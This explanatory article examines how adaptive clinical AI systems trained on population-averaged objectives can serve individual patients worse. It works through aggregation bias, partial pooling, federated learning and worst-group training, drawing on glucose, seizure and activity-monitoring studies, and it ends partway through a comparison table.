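# Conflicts between population-level learning objectives and individual patient care in adaptive clinical AI systems

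## What is an adaptive clinical AI system, and whose benefit is it trained for?

An adaptive clinical AI system is medical software whose model keeps learning from new data after patients and clinics start to use it. The model turns a patient's data into a prediction or a recommendation, and the new data usually come from the patients the system serves. Developers normally score the learning by an average over many people, whereas a doctor or nurse owes a duty to one patient at a time. Improving the average usually improves care for that patient too, but not always.

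Take a child with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. She wears a continuous glucose monitor: a sensor under the skin reads her glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to a phone. Software condenses each week into a few figures, such as the share of time she spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the share above and below that range, and the size of the swings. From these figures a model estimates whether the week ahead is likely to bring dangerous highs, and if the estimate passes a threshold her parents get a warning. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, give the target an exact form. They count a week as high-risk if it has more than three episodes in which glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for at least 180 minutes. (They worked on past records of 496 young people and did not test a live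 alarm in families' homes.)

Over the week, the monitor records whether the highs occur. The child's figures and the outcome together form one labelled example. The developer receives a copy, adds it to the examples from other children, refits the model and sends the new version to every phone, including hers.

Parts of this loop already run in clinics. Healio's *AI predicts glucose level changes in children with type 1 diabetes* (2024) describes a programme in which an app notifies families when a child qualifies for extra help, and alerts the care team if the family accepts. The programme's models at first predicted that 65% of the children would have a spike in A1C, a measure of average blood glucose over roughly three months, within 90 days. After the team began to intervene remotely, the share fell below 25%. This is the programme's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes may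 explain some or all of the drop. Such interventions also complicate retraining, because a child helped by a warning appears in the next training set as a child who did well. The new data therefore mix the course of the illness with the system's effect on it.

### Locked and adaptive systems

Most clinical AI has no such loop. A locked system gives the same output for the same input until its maker replaces the model. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, explain that makers lock a model to prevent behaviour that nobody has evaluated from emerging in use. However, a locked model does not adapt when the conditions in which it is used change.

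The resulting problem is usually called dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives some everyday examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different diseases with them. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, prompting people to ask for a test they would never otherwise have requested. For the glucose monitor, a new type of sensor would be enough to cause dataset shift.

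Retraining is the standard remedy, and Hatherley sets out three schedules for it:

- Under conventional updating, nobody watches the system closely. A user's complaint or an occasional audit brings a problem to light, and the developer then gathers data and retrains when the opportunity allows.
- Under dynamic updating, the developer monitors performance all the time, for instance with automatic checks for drift and for bias, but still collects training data as the need arises and carries out each update as a separate operation.
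- Under continuous updating, monitoring and retraining form one standing loop. Routine care supplies a steady stream of new data, and the aim is to keep improving the system as well as to stop it from getting worse.

Burgon and colleagues distinguish models that change with every new sample from models that change in discrete steps, each of which produces a numbered version. They list the usual triggers for a step: a known change in the input, an observed drop in performance, a large stock of new data, or new technology. Updating in steps lets the developer test each new version before it is used on patients. A family whose monitor gets a new model twice a year uses the same model every night between updates, but will use many versions over the course of a childhood.

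The word "adaptive" has no settled meaning. Burgon and colleagues use it only for systems that change in steps, while the FDA glossary of digital health terms lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning in general. The broad sense covers both uses and includes any model that changes after deployment by learning from new data.

### What the training optimises

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. Good values are those that make a chosen quantity, the learning objective, as large or as small as possible. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022), the philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow used a textbook description of machine learning as programming computers to "optimize a performance criterion using example data or past experience". Developers have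 to choose that criterion, and the computer will minimise whatever error they specify, whether or not it is the one a patient would care about.

For the glucose model a natural choice runs as follows. For each recorded week, compare the predicted probability of a high-risk week with what happened, and charge a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the truth. With N weeks on record, the objective is

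average error = (penalty for week 1 + penalty for week 2 + … + penalty for week N) / N

and training looks for the parameters that make this figure smallest. Nothing in the sum protects any particular child. Suppose that one adjustment lowers the penalty by 1 point for each of 90 children and raises it by 5 points for each of 10 others. The total falls by 90 and rises by 50, so the adjustment counts as an improvement. An objective with this property, in which some patients' gains can offset another's loss, is a population-level objective.

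Developers have good reasons to work this way. One child's record contains few or no severe weeks, so a model fitted to her alone would have almost no examples of them to learn from. The developer also does not know during training who the next user will be. The model's average performance on past patients is a fair estimate of how it will perform on a new patient from the same population, but no comparable estimate exists for a particular child who has not yet worn a sensor.

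"An average over patients" is a slight simplification, because the sum usually runs over records. In the data that Bilionis and colleagues used, each child contributed between 2 and 57 weeks. If each week counts once, the child with the longest record has more than 28 times the weight of the child with the shortest. Unless the developer reweights the sum so that each child counts equally, training gives more weight to the children who wear their sensors most consistently, and they may well not be the children in most danger.

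### Whose data, for whose benefit

How far the average can drift from the individual depends on whose data go into it and who uses the result.

The simplest case is a personal model, which learns from one patient to help that same patient. Hatherley and Sparrow point to wearable and implanted devices that detect abnormal heart rhythms or low glucose in a particular wearer, or predict seizures in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Because such a model is trained for average performance across one patient's days, training can make it less accurate on some days in exchange for greater accuracy on others, but not less accurate for that patient in order to benefit someone else. However, the model has little data to learn from, especially in the first weeks, when a newly diagnosed child may need warnings most.

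A system can also learn from one site's patients to improve its performance at that site. Hatherley and Sparrow mention models of hospital readmission, and of heart attack risk within a particular community. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such tuning. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays at one of three American hospitals and tested them at the other two. For each pairing of an original and a new hospital, they then retrained the model on 5,000 examples from the new hospital and tested it again at both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC at the new hospital rose in all six pairings, by 0.075 on average. At the original hospital it fell by 0.176 on average. For example, retraining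 the model from the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda on Boston patients raised its AUC in Boston from 0.645 to 0.883 and lowered it in Bethesda from 0.835 to 0.691.

The retraining used only the new hospital's images, and mixing old ones back in should reduce the loss. Even so, the result makes it hard to call any single version of the model an improvement for both hospitals. If each hospital keeps its own copy, the Boston patients gain and the Bethesda patients lose nothing, but if both must share one, somebody has to decide how much accuracy one group should lose so that the other can gain. Separate copies also cause a problem, because they drift apart. Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals, enters the same facts about two matching patients, and gets two different diagnoses from nominally the same product.

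The remaining arrangement is a pooled model, trained on many patients' data and applied to all of them. The glucose monitor in the opening example works this way. Pooling gives the developer far more examples, including rare events, and gives every user the same model. It is also the arrangement in which other patients' gains can most easily mask one patient's loss.

Federated learning is a form of pooling that trains a shared model across hospitals or devices while the raw data stay where they are. The FDA glossary gives the example of hospitals that build a heart disease model together. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' data and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a better shared model, and the cycle can start again. The main attraction of federated learning in health care has been privacy.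 Hatherley and Sparrow write that it could also keep copies of a model from drifting apart, because every site then learns from the same pool. They also note that it requires local computing equipment, common data formats, and, for implants, a channel for sending and receiving updates that a hacker might exploit.

Federated learning changes where the data are stored but does not by itself change whose benefit the model is trained for. The server still combines updates from many sites into one model, commonly weighting each site by the number of records it used, so a large hospital influences the result more than a small one. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that, in some settings, keeping all copies of the model identical is possible only at the expense of particular patients or groups.

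### Where care and training part, and where they agree

A clinician treating the child looks for the option with the best expected outcome for that child, given everything the clinic knows about her. Training adjusts the system's parameters to get the best average result across everyone in the data, who represent the system's future users. These goals can conflict when improving the average means a worse result for some people.

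That concession can benefit other patients who use the system at the same time. An alarm threshold that suits most children may be wrong for a child with unusual glucose patterns. It can also benefit future patients, when current patients give something up so that later ones do better. How much current patients give up depends a good deal on what the system does. A monitor that only issues warnings can learn from readings it collects anyway, so the child loses little beyond some privacy. But a system that recommends insulin doses might learn faster by suggesting a dose that is not, on present evidence, the best one for her.

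Still, the two aims agree more often than this suggests. A newly diagnosed child has no history, so any useful warning her parents receive in the first week depends on the records of children who wore sensors before her. Her own records later help other children, and they help her too if the model is updated while she still uses the monitor. Lowering the average error also doesn't always require making predictions worse for some patients. If the model has enough data on each kind of patient, and enough information to tell the kinds apart, the surest way to lower the average error is to predict accurately for each kind.

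A model that doesn't learn from new data can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis prediction model, made by the records company Epic, that performed much worse in a new hospital than its developer had first reported. Locking a model prevents unexpected changes from updates, but it also preserves errors that newer data might have corrected.

### How much learning happens after deployment

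Makers have rarely retrained authorised AI medical devices on new data, as far as public documents show. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI software it had cleared until then was typically locked. Wu and colleagues later searched the agency's authorisation records up to July 2023 and found 416 distinct AI devices, 101 of which had been updated at least once. Makers reported retraining the model on new data for only six devices, or 1.4% of the 416. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new or additional prediction task, such as extending a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows. For three of the six retrained devices, the makers gave some idea of how much data they had added (the maker of a prostate MRI product mentioned 400 scans). For the other three, they said only that the dataset was larger or that they had added training data.

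Six is probably an undercount, because another 22 devices reported unspecified changes to the model, and the method could detect an update only if the maker filed for a new authorisation. Still, one reason to expect few updates is that changes to a device already on the market generally require a further submission to the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Wu and colleagues also cite the expense of gathering and labelling new data.

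There seems to be no newer count of retraining. The closest substitute is a count of devices with a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out listed changes without a new submission each time. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans in 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This percentage and the earlier one do not form a trend, because a maker may hold a plan and never use it, or may retrain without one by filing a new submission.

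Neither figure is evidence of continuous learning. All six retrained devices in the older count reached users as new versions under new authorisations, so they were periodic releases of otherwise locked models. On this evidence, a monitor that adjusts itself after each child's week is still mostly a research design. However, the counts cover only products on the FDA's list, and a model that a hospital builds and retrains for its own patients may never appear there.

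## How can a model that is best on average be worse for a particular patient?

The answer begins with the average error that training minimises. In symbols, for N records, it is

R(f) = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is the data in record i, yᵢ is what actually happened, L is the penalty on a wrong prediction, and Σ stands for the sum over all N records. If the records fall into two groups, A and B, the same quantity is

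R(f) = (A's share of the records × A's average error) + (B's share × B's average error)

A group with 10% of the records has 10% of the weight in the overall average error. If a change to the model raises the error by 1 point for everyone else, the group's average error has to fall by more than 9 points for the overall average to improve.

### One correction for two groups

Suppose a glucose sensor reads correctly in 90% of children and 10 mg/dL too low in the other 10%. The software can add one fixed correction, c, to everybody's readings. The right correction is 0 for the majority and 10 for the minority. If the penalty is the squared error, a common choice for numerical predictions, the average is

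0.9c² + 0.1(10 − c)²

This average is lowest at c = 1, where its slope, 1.8c − 0.2(10 − c), equals zero. Each child in the majority then has a squared error of 1 and each child in the minority has a squared error of 81, for an average of 9. No other single correction gives a lower average, even though 1 is not the right correction for any of the children.

More data of the same kind would not help. Even with a million children, the best value of c would still be 1, because the error comes from using one number for two groups. But if the penalty were the distance from the right value instead of its square, the average penalty would be lowest at c = 0, and the minority would get no correction.

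Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this problem aggregation bias. It arises when developers use one model for groups that have different outcomes for the same inputs. They distinguish it from representation bias, in which the training data contain too few examples of some group. Collecting more examples from the smaller group can fix representation bias but not aggregation bias. Even if the children in the sensor example were split equally between the two corrections, the best shared value would be 5, and every child would have a squared error of 25.

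Studies suggest that A1C, a measure of blood glucose over three months, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex, and the complications of diabetes also differ between ethnic groups. Suresh and Guttag conclude that a single model for predicting complications is unlikely to be best for any group, even if the training data represent all groups equally.

### Telling the model which group a patient is in

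In the sensor example, if the software can identify the children who need the correction, it can add 10 for them and 0 for the rest without making any child's reading worse. Real clinical models often include age, sex or other group terms for this reason. However, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that such terms can raise average accuracy and still make predictions worse for some of those groups.

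One constructed example has 101 patients. The 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, and the 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A model that ignores age and sex does best by predicting "no disease" for everyone, which produces 50 errors. A second model adds one amount to a patient's risk score for being young and another for being female. To identify both the young men and the older women, each amount must be large enough to push a patient over the threshold by itself. Young women receive both amounts, so the model wrongly flags all 24. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors are on young women, for whom the first model made none.

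The same thing happens with real records. In a dataset of 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), adding age and sex to a standard model lowered the training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues also saw the effect in test data, and then examined six clinical datasets. On four of them, the most common kind of model gave at least one group significantly less accurate predictions than that group would have got by using a model without group terms or by entering another group's details. Their significance threshold was a fairly lenient 10%, and some groups were small, so the exact count matters less than the fact that the pattern recurs.

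Training a separate model for each group avoids simply adding up the effects of group attributes, but leaves each model with less data. On a dataset that recorded HIV status, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%. On a heart dataset, a different way of coding the groups removed the disadvantage for older men but created one for older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no technique that worked in every case. They recommend measuring the gain for each group and using whichever available model works best for it. For example, in a model of death after acute kidney injury, including race raised the error for black men by 2.7 percentage points, and using the version without race for those men would avoid that increase. This doesn't make anyone else's predictions worse, but the developer needs enough patients in every group to tell which model is better,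 and small groups often have too few.

### Mixing one patient's data with everyone's

A developer could keep dividing the groups until each contains one patient, which would produce a personal model for each. The weakness of personal models is a lack of data. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates a value for each patient from a weighted mix of that patient's data and everyone's.

To find the right mix, suppose that patients' true values vary around a population mean m with variance t². A single reading from a patient varies around that patient's true value with variance s². The average of n readings therefore has an error variance of s²/n. The partial-pooling estimate is

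estimate = w × (patient's own average) + (1 − w) × m

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the patient's own data. The estimate can be wrong because the readings are noisy, or because m is not this patient's true value. Averaged over all patients, the squared error is

w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

A larger w raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when w × s²/n = (1 − w) × t², which gives

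w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same weight from Bayes' rule. The weight on a patient's own data increases with the variation between patients, the precision of the patient's readings, and the number of readings.

If t² = 1, s² = 20 and n = 20, then s²/n = 1 and w = 0.5, so the estimate lies halfway between the patient's own average and the population mean. Its average squared error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, compared with 1 for either the patient's own average or the population mean alone.

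That figure is an average over patients. For a patient whose true value lies at distance d from the mean, the expected squared error is

0.25 + 0.25d²

The error is 0.25 for a typical patient with d = 0, but 2.5 for a patient with d = 3, which is two and a half times the error from using that patient's own readings alone. The two methods have equal error at d² = 3, or d of about 1.73. If true values follow a normal distribution, about 8% of patients lie further from the mean than that, and their estimates are worse, on average, than if the system had used only their own readings.

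For other values of n, the break-even point is d² = 2t² + s²/n. In the table, t² = 1 and s² = 20 throughout, and only the number of readings changes. All errors are expected squared errors.

| Own readings (n) | Weight on own data (w) | Average error, partial pooling | Error, own data alone | Share of patients worse off with pooling | Error with pooling for a patient at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
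| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | almost none | 8.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.4% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 14% | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.07 |

With one reading, pooling helps even the very unusual patient in the last column, whose error falls from 20 to 8.2. By the fifth reading, an estimate from that patient's own readings alone would be more accurate. As readings accumulate, the share of patients who lose by pooling rises towards 16%, but the amount they lose shrinks to almost nothing. The harm is therefore greatest at intermediate numbers of readings, when an unusual patient has enough data to do better without pooling but the system still pulls the estimate strongly towards the mean. A model that keeps w fixed as a patient's readings accumulate would prolong that period.

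### Does anyone know who the unusual patients are?

A defender of pooling can reply that d is unknown. A child whose readings average 3 units above the mean may be unusual, or she may be an ordinary child with a run of noisy readings. When the assumptions about the population hold, partial pooling gives the best available estimate for every child with those readings, so a doctor who knew only the readings and the population figures would have no reason to prefer a different one. The 8% are therefore worse off only from the viewpoint of someone who knows their true values.

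This is a good reply, but it assumes the doctor knows nothing else about the child. Efron's chapter gives a baseball example in which people did know more. It uses the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pooling cut the total squared error to 28% of the error from using each player's own early average. Roberto Clemente had hit .400, and pooling lowered his prediction to .294. He went on to hit .346, so his own early average was too high by about as much as the pooled figure was too low. Baseball fans already knew that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, but the formula had no way to include that knowledge. Similarly, a clinician may know that a child has a second illness or takes a drug that affects her glucose, which makes the population behind m the wrong comparison for her.

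Charles Stein and Willard James proved in 1961 that a pooling formula of this kind, with the weight estimated from the data, has a lower expected total squared error than separate averages whenever there are at least three quantities to estimate, whatever their true values. (Pulling the estimates towards their own mean, as in the baseball case, requires at least four.) The theorem doesn't guarantee a lower error for each individual quantity. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Over 1,000 runs, pooling improved the estimates of the first nine and lowered the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

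### Small groups often gain the most

Small groups often have the most to gain from pooling data with other groups, because estimates based only on their own data are the noisiest. Pooling therefore does not generally harm minorities to benefit the majority.

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyzes how hospitals decide whether to join a federated model or rely on their own patients. Its theoretical model uses the same two quantities as the derivation above, the noise variance and the variance between hospitals, which are 10 and 1 in its worked example. Three hospitals with 5 patients each have an expected squared error of 2 if they work alone and 1.3 if they share one model. With 25 patients each, the error is 0.4 if they work alone and 0.8 if they share. Working alone becomes more accurate above roughly 10 patients per hospital, which is the ratio of the noise variance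 to the variance between hospitals.

When two hospitals have 5 patients each and a third has 25, a model shared by all three lowers each small hospital's error from 2 to 1.55 but slightly raises the large hospital's, from 0.40 to 0.41. The small hospitals would have an even lower error, 1.5, if they shared only with each other, because the large hospital's patients make up most of the three-way average.

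The large hospital need not do worse if each hospital can mix the shared model with its own. In another example, three hospitals have 30 patients each and one has 300. When each hospital chooses its own best weight for this mix, the small hospitals' error falls from 0.333 to 0.280 and the large hospital's falls from 0.0333 to 0.0326.

These figures are averages over all the hospitals that might be in each position. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that no hospital knows whether its patients are unusual, so their result shows that a small hospital with no known peculiarity should expect to gain by joining. A group known to be very different should not join. In the sensor example, the shared correction leaves the minority with a squared error of 81. If one comparison of the sensor with a blood test has a noise variance of 20, a single comparison from one minority child estimates the minority's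 correction better than the pooled data from all the children.

### Identical copies or local copies

Makers of adaptive systems used at several sites face a choice between local learning, which lets the copies diverge, and federated learning, which keeps them identical. Hatherley and Sparrow call differences between copies in use at the same time "synchronic variation", and changes in a system over time "diachronic evolution".

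There is an ethical argument for letting copies of a model diverge. Locked models are often trained on data with few patients from minority groups, and a copy that learns from its local patients may serve those groups better. But Hatherley and Sparrow also warn that a copy can settle on a poor solution and stop improving while copies elsewhere keep improving, which would leave its patients with an effectively obsolete product. Regulators would also have to monitor every copy, since they could infer little about the others from approving one.

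Identical copies avoid those problems but can suffer from aggregation bias. Hatherley and Sparrow draw on Futoma, Simons and colleagues, who argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020) that the demand for models that work everywhere often produces models that work poorly in many places. In their hypothetical case, a large hospital builds a system to identify patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The system works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because it has learned patterns that hold only under the large hospital's programme to control antibiotic use, and the rural hospital has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the large hospital to give up a system that helps its own patients.

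They accept that some tasks suit a general model. Reading eye scans for diabetic damage may be one, and research into the biology of a disease is another, because local habits should not affect the answer. Predicting death in intensive care is different because many of these deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, so the model partly learns how local doctors and families make that decision. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes a similar distinction in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He says models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone, but for other tasks hospitals could share the method for building a useful local model instead of the model itself. A letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), proposes that hospitals repeatedly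 test models on their own patients instead of relying on a test done elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that a smaller amount of local data can be more useful than a larger amount from elsewhere. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive-care predictions across hospitals, found that simpler models trained only on local data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. Because the models differed in complexity as well as in training data, the simplicity of the local models may explain part of the difference.

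Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that preventing divergence between copies involves a trade-off between the health of dominant groups and that of marginalised groups. This is true in some cases but too general. Local copies help a minority only if it is concentrated at particular sites. If every hospital has the same 90:10 mix of children as in the sensor example, every local copy will learn a correction of 1, and the minority will be as badly off as under a shared model. Where a minority is small but not very different from other patients, the hospital figures above suggest that a shared model may help it most.

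Partial pooling works for sites as well as for patients, so a hospital doesn't have to choose between a shared model and a local one. It can combine the two and give the local model more weight as its own data accumulate. The hospitals' models still differ, which leaves regulators with most of the same work, but the shared component limits how far a few unusual cases can shift the model at a small site.

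### Protecting the patients who do worst

A developer can also change what training minimises. A worst-group objective looks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise the larger of R_A(f) and R_B(f)

In the sensor example, this gives a correction of 5. The minority's squared error falls from 81 to 25, the majority's rises from 1 to 25, and the average rises from 9 to 25. Whether that is fairer depends on how much harm an error of each size does. The change is worthwhile if an error of 9 mg/dL affects treatment and an error of 5 mg/dL doesn't. But if an error of 5 mg/dL is enough to cause false alarms, nine children now get them in order to reduce the error for one child, whose correction is still wrong.

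Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly object that methods for equalising performance between groups can do so by making predictions worse for the better-served groups instead of improving them for the others. Also, if one group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, that group will have the highest error under any model, and training may reduce accuracy for everyone else while barely improving that group's predictions.

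Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared worst-group training with several versions of standard training on electronic health records. They concluded that improving predictions for particular groups beyond what standard practice achieves may require more examples, or less noisy measurements and outcomes. That makes sense if the main obstacle is a lack of information about the group, because changing the training objective doesn't add any information.

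Another limit of worst-group training is that the developer must list the groups in advance, and an unusual patient may not belong to any of them. An older statistical approach needs no list. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, point out that pooling methods can do well overall and still "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". They take up a 1952 proposal by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, which minimises the average error while keeping the expected error below a fixed ceiling for every possible true value. The developer sets the ceiling somewhat above the error that a patient's own data alone would give.

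In 1971, Efron and Carl Morris proposed a simple rule of this kind, which pools as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the patient's own average. In the earlier example with 20 readings, pooling moves every estimate halfway to the mean. With a limit of 1 unit, a patient whose readings average 6 units above the mean gets an estimate 5 units above it instead of 3. Under ordinary pooling, a patient whose true value is 6 units from the mean has an expected squared error of 9.25. With the limit, no patient's expected squared error can exceed 2, and the average over all patients rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53. In the baseball data, a limit of one standard error moves Clemente's prediction from .294 to .334, close to the .346 he achieved, and loses about 10% of the overall gain from pooling.

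This protection has little downside, but it depends on the patient having some data. A child who has just put on her first sensor has almost no readings, so an estimate based on them alone would be very poor. A ceiling just above that estimate's error would hardly restrict the model.

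## Do pooled models serve individuals worse in health monitoring?

The formulas above predict that other people's data help most when a patient has few readings, and can make a model less accurate for an unusual patient who has more. Researchers have tested this with wearable sensors, glucose monitors and seizure detectors by comparing pooled and personal models on the same people. Some personal models learn from one person's data alone. Others are pooled models that are then trained further on that person's data, which is called fine-tuning.

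Fine-tuned models often have the lowest average error, but fine-tuning makes predictions worse for some people. A model trained only on one person's data often does worse than a pooled model when that person has little data.

### Activity and daily habits

Activity recognition means working out from a motion sensor what the wearer is doing. Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, used recordings of 15 people doing eight activities, such as walking, lying down and climbing stairs. They trained a pooled model on 80% of everyone's data and a personal model for each person on 80% of that person's data, then tested the models on the rest. All 15 people got more accurate results from their personal model than from the pooled one. But on test data from the whole group, the personal models were right 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the pooled model.

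The test favoured the personal models because the training and test data came from the same short sessions, in which each person did most activities for about ten minutes. A model that recognises the second half of a walk may not recognise a walk a month later, when the sensor is in a slightly different position.

In another experiment, Peretti and colleagues removed one activity from each person's training data. A model trained only on that person's data could never recognise the missing activity, but a federated model often could, because it had learned the activity from other people's data. Fine-tuning the federated model to each person made it worse at recognising the missing activity for all 15 people. The same weakness would matter in a fall detector worn by someone who has never fallen, or in a glucose alarm for a child who has never had a severe low.

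Personal models are better suited than pooled models to habits that differ between people but stay regular within each person. Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, trained six kinds of neural network on data from 382 people and tested them on 200 others, before and after fine-tuning to each person. For sleep forecasts up to eight days ahead, five of the six pooled models were less accurate than a rule that repeated the person's last recorded value. After fine-tuning, all six were more accurate than the rule. Fine-tuning reduced the best pooled model's error from 34 to 22 minutes. Its standard deviation across people also fell, from 34 to 15 minutes, which suggests that the people with the largest errors gained the most.

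These gains may be overstated. Nicolaou and colleagues do not describe holding out some of each person's days from fine-tuning for testing, and a model will look better on days it was trained on. Their abstract also reports error reductions of 16% to 60%, but the detailed results for step counts at eight days range from a 19% reduction to a 7% increase, depending on the kind of network.

### Who gains and who loses

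Few studies give results person by person. As an exception, de Rooij and Hunyadi (2025), in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection*, show scores for each of 15 people with epilepsy. Their software detects seizures from electrodes behind the ear. To adapt a pooled model to one patient, it looks for the parameters that minimise

(average error on the patient's own data) + μ × (squared distance from the pooled model's parameters)

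A large μ keeps the adapted model close to the pooled one, and a small μ lets it follow the patient's data. μ therefore works much like the weight in partial pooling. In each round, the researchers trained the model on one of the patient's seizures and some ordinary recording, then tested it on the patient's other seizures.

When the models were set to catch about the same share of seizures, 63%, the pooled model averaged 12 false alarms a day, the model trained only on the patient's own data averaged 26, and the adapted model averaged 5. The F1 score, which combines the share of seizures caught with the share of alarms that are real (1 is perfect), was 0.49 for the pooled model, 0.35 for the patient-only model and 0.52 for the adapted model.

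The adapted model had the best F1 score for 9 of the 15 patients but scored worse than the pooled model for 5 others. For most of these 5, it seems that the pooled model already worked well and a model based on the patient's own data worked badly. The exact split is uncertain because some patients had as few as five seizures, so one more missed seizure can change a score considerably.

All 15 patients had the same μ. When de Rooij and Hunyadi picked the best μ for each patient, the average F1 score rose to 0.58, and the personalised model still did worse than the pooled model for only two patients. This is an upper limit on what a real device could achieve, because the researchers chose each μ after seeing the test results. The result still suggests that developers should decide patient by patient how far to personalise, and keep the pooled model for patients it already serves well. This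 requires enough recorded seizures from each patient to compare the pooled and personalised models.

*Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* compared pooled and personal models in college students and also found that personalisation had uneven effects. The pooled models did no better than chance. The personal models scored 1.17 times the chance level with one algorithm and did not clearly beat chance with the other three. They scored about twice the chance level for the students they worked well for, and close to chance for the rest. However, the researchers used these same scores to sort the students into the two groups, so the sorting itself produced some of the difference.

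Federated learning between hospital units has a similar mix of effects. *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (2025) compares a shared model with models that individual intensive care units trained on their own patients. On average, the shared model detected two cases of sepsis that the local model missed for every one that only the local model detected. The shared model detected more cases than the local model in every unit but one. Even in the units where it did better overall, some patients would have been better off with the local model.

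### Glucose

Personal models also do better on average in many glucose studies. *Double-Layer Simplified Complex Interval Neural Network Stacking for Blood Glucose Prediction* reports that personalisation lowered the average error by 15.2% to 17.5% in five people with diabetes. Predictions also improved for another five people in the study. The researchers had chosen these five to be representative, with ages and body mass indexes in the middle half of the group, so their results cannot show how a pooled model performs for unusual patients.

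Personalising a model may require fitting only a few values to each person. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) uses equations that describe how the body handles glucose and insulin. Replacing six population values with values fitted to each person cut the error in 30-minute forecasts by more than half, and fitting two more made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the equations with standard values are a weaker baseline than a modern model trained on many people's records.

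Which model serves a patient better can also depend on which mistakes matter most. In *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution*, personal models were best at predicting low glucose, although a general model came close over short periods. The general model was as good or better at recognising when no low was coming. A family might therefore prefer the personal model if they fear missing a low at night, or the general model if they have started to ignore false alarms.

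Some people are hard to predict with any model. *Predicting postprandial glucose excursions to personalize dietary interventions for type-2 diabetes management* trained personal models on about six days of data to predict glucose spikes after meals. The average F1 score was 76%, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 100%. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes*, Mosquera-Lopez and Jacobs found that accuracy was related to how much a person's glucose varies. A low score under a pooled model therefore does not by itself show that pooling caused it.

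### When other people's data help or hurt

Negative transfer occurs when data from dissimilar people make a model worse for a particular person. *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (Yang, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of using other people's data, training on the first half of each person's record and testing on the second half. The table gives one kind of network's average error in predicting self-rated loneliness (from 0 to 100), the rise in glucose after a meal, and the next night's sleep efficiency. The units differ between columns.

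| Data used for training | Loneliness | Glucose after a meal | Sleep efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 33.2 | 2,760 | 0.399 |
| Own data only | 18.8 | 3,825 | 0.451 |
| Own and everyone else's, treated alike | 21.8 | 2,538 | 0.387 |
| Other people, then fine-tuned on own data | 17.8 | 2,988 | 0.390 |
| People in the same cluster | 17.1 | 2,755 | 0.366 |
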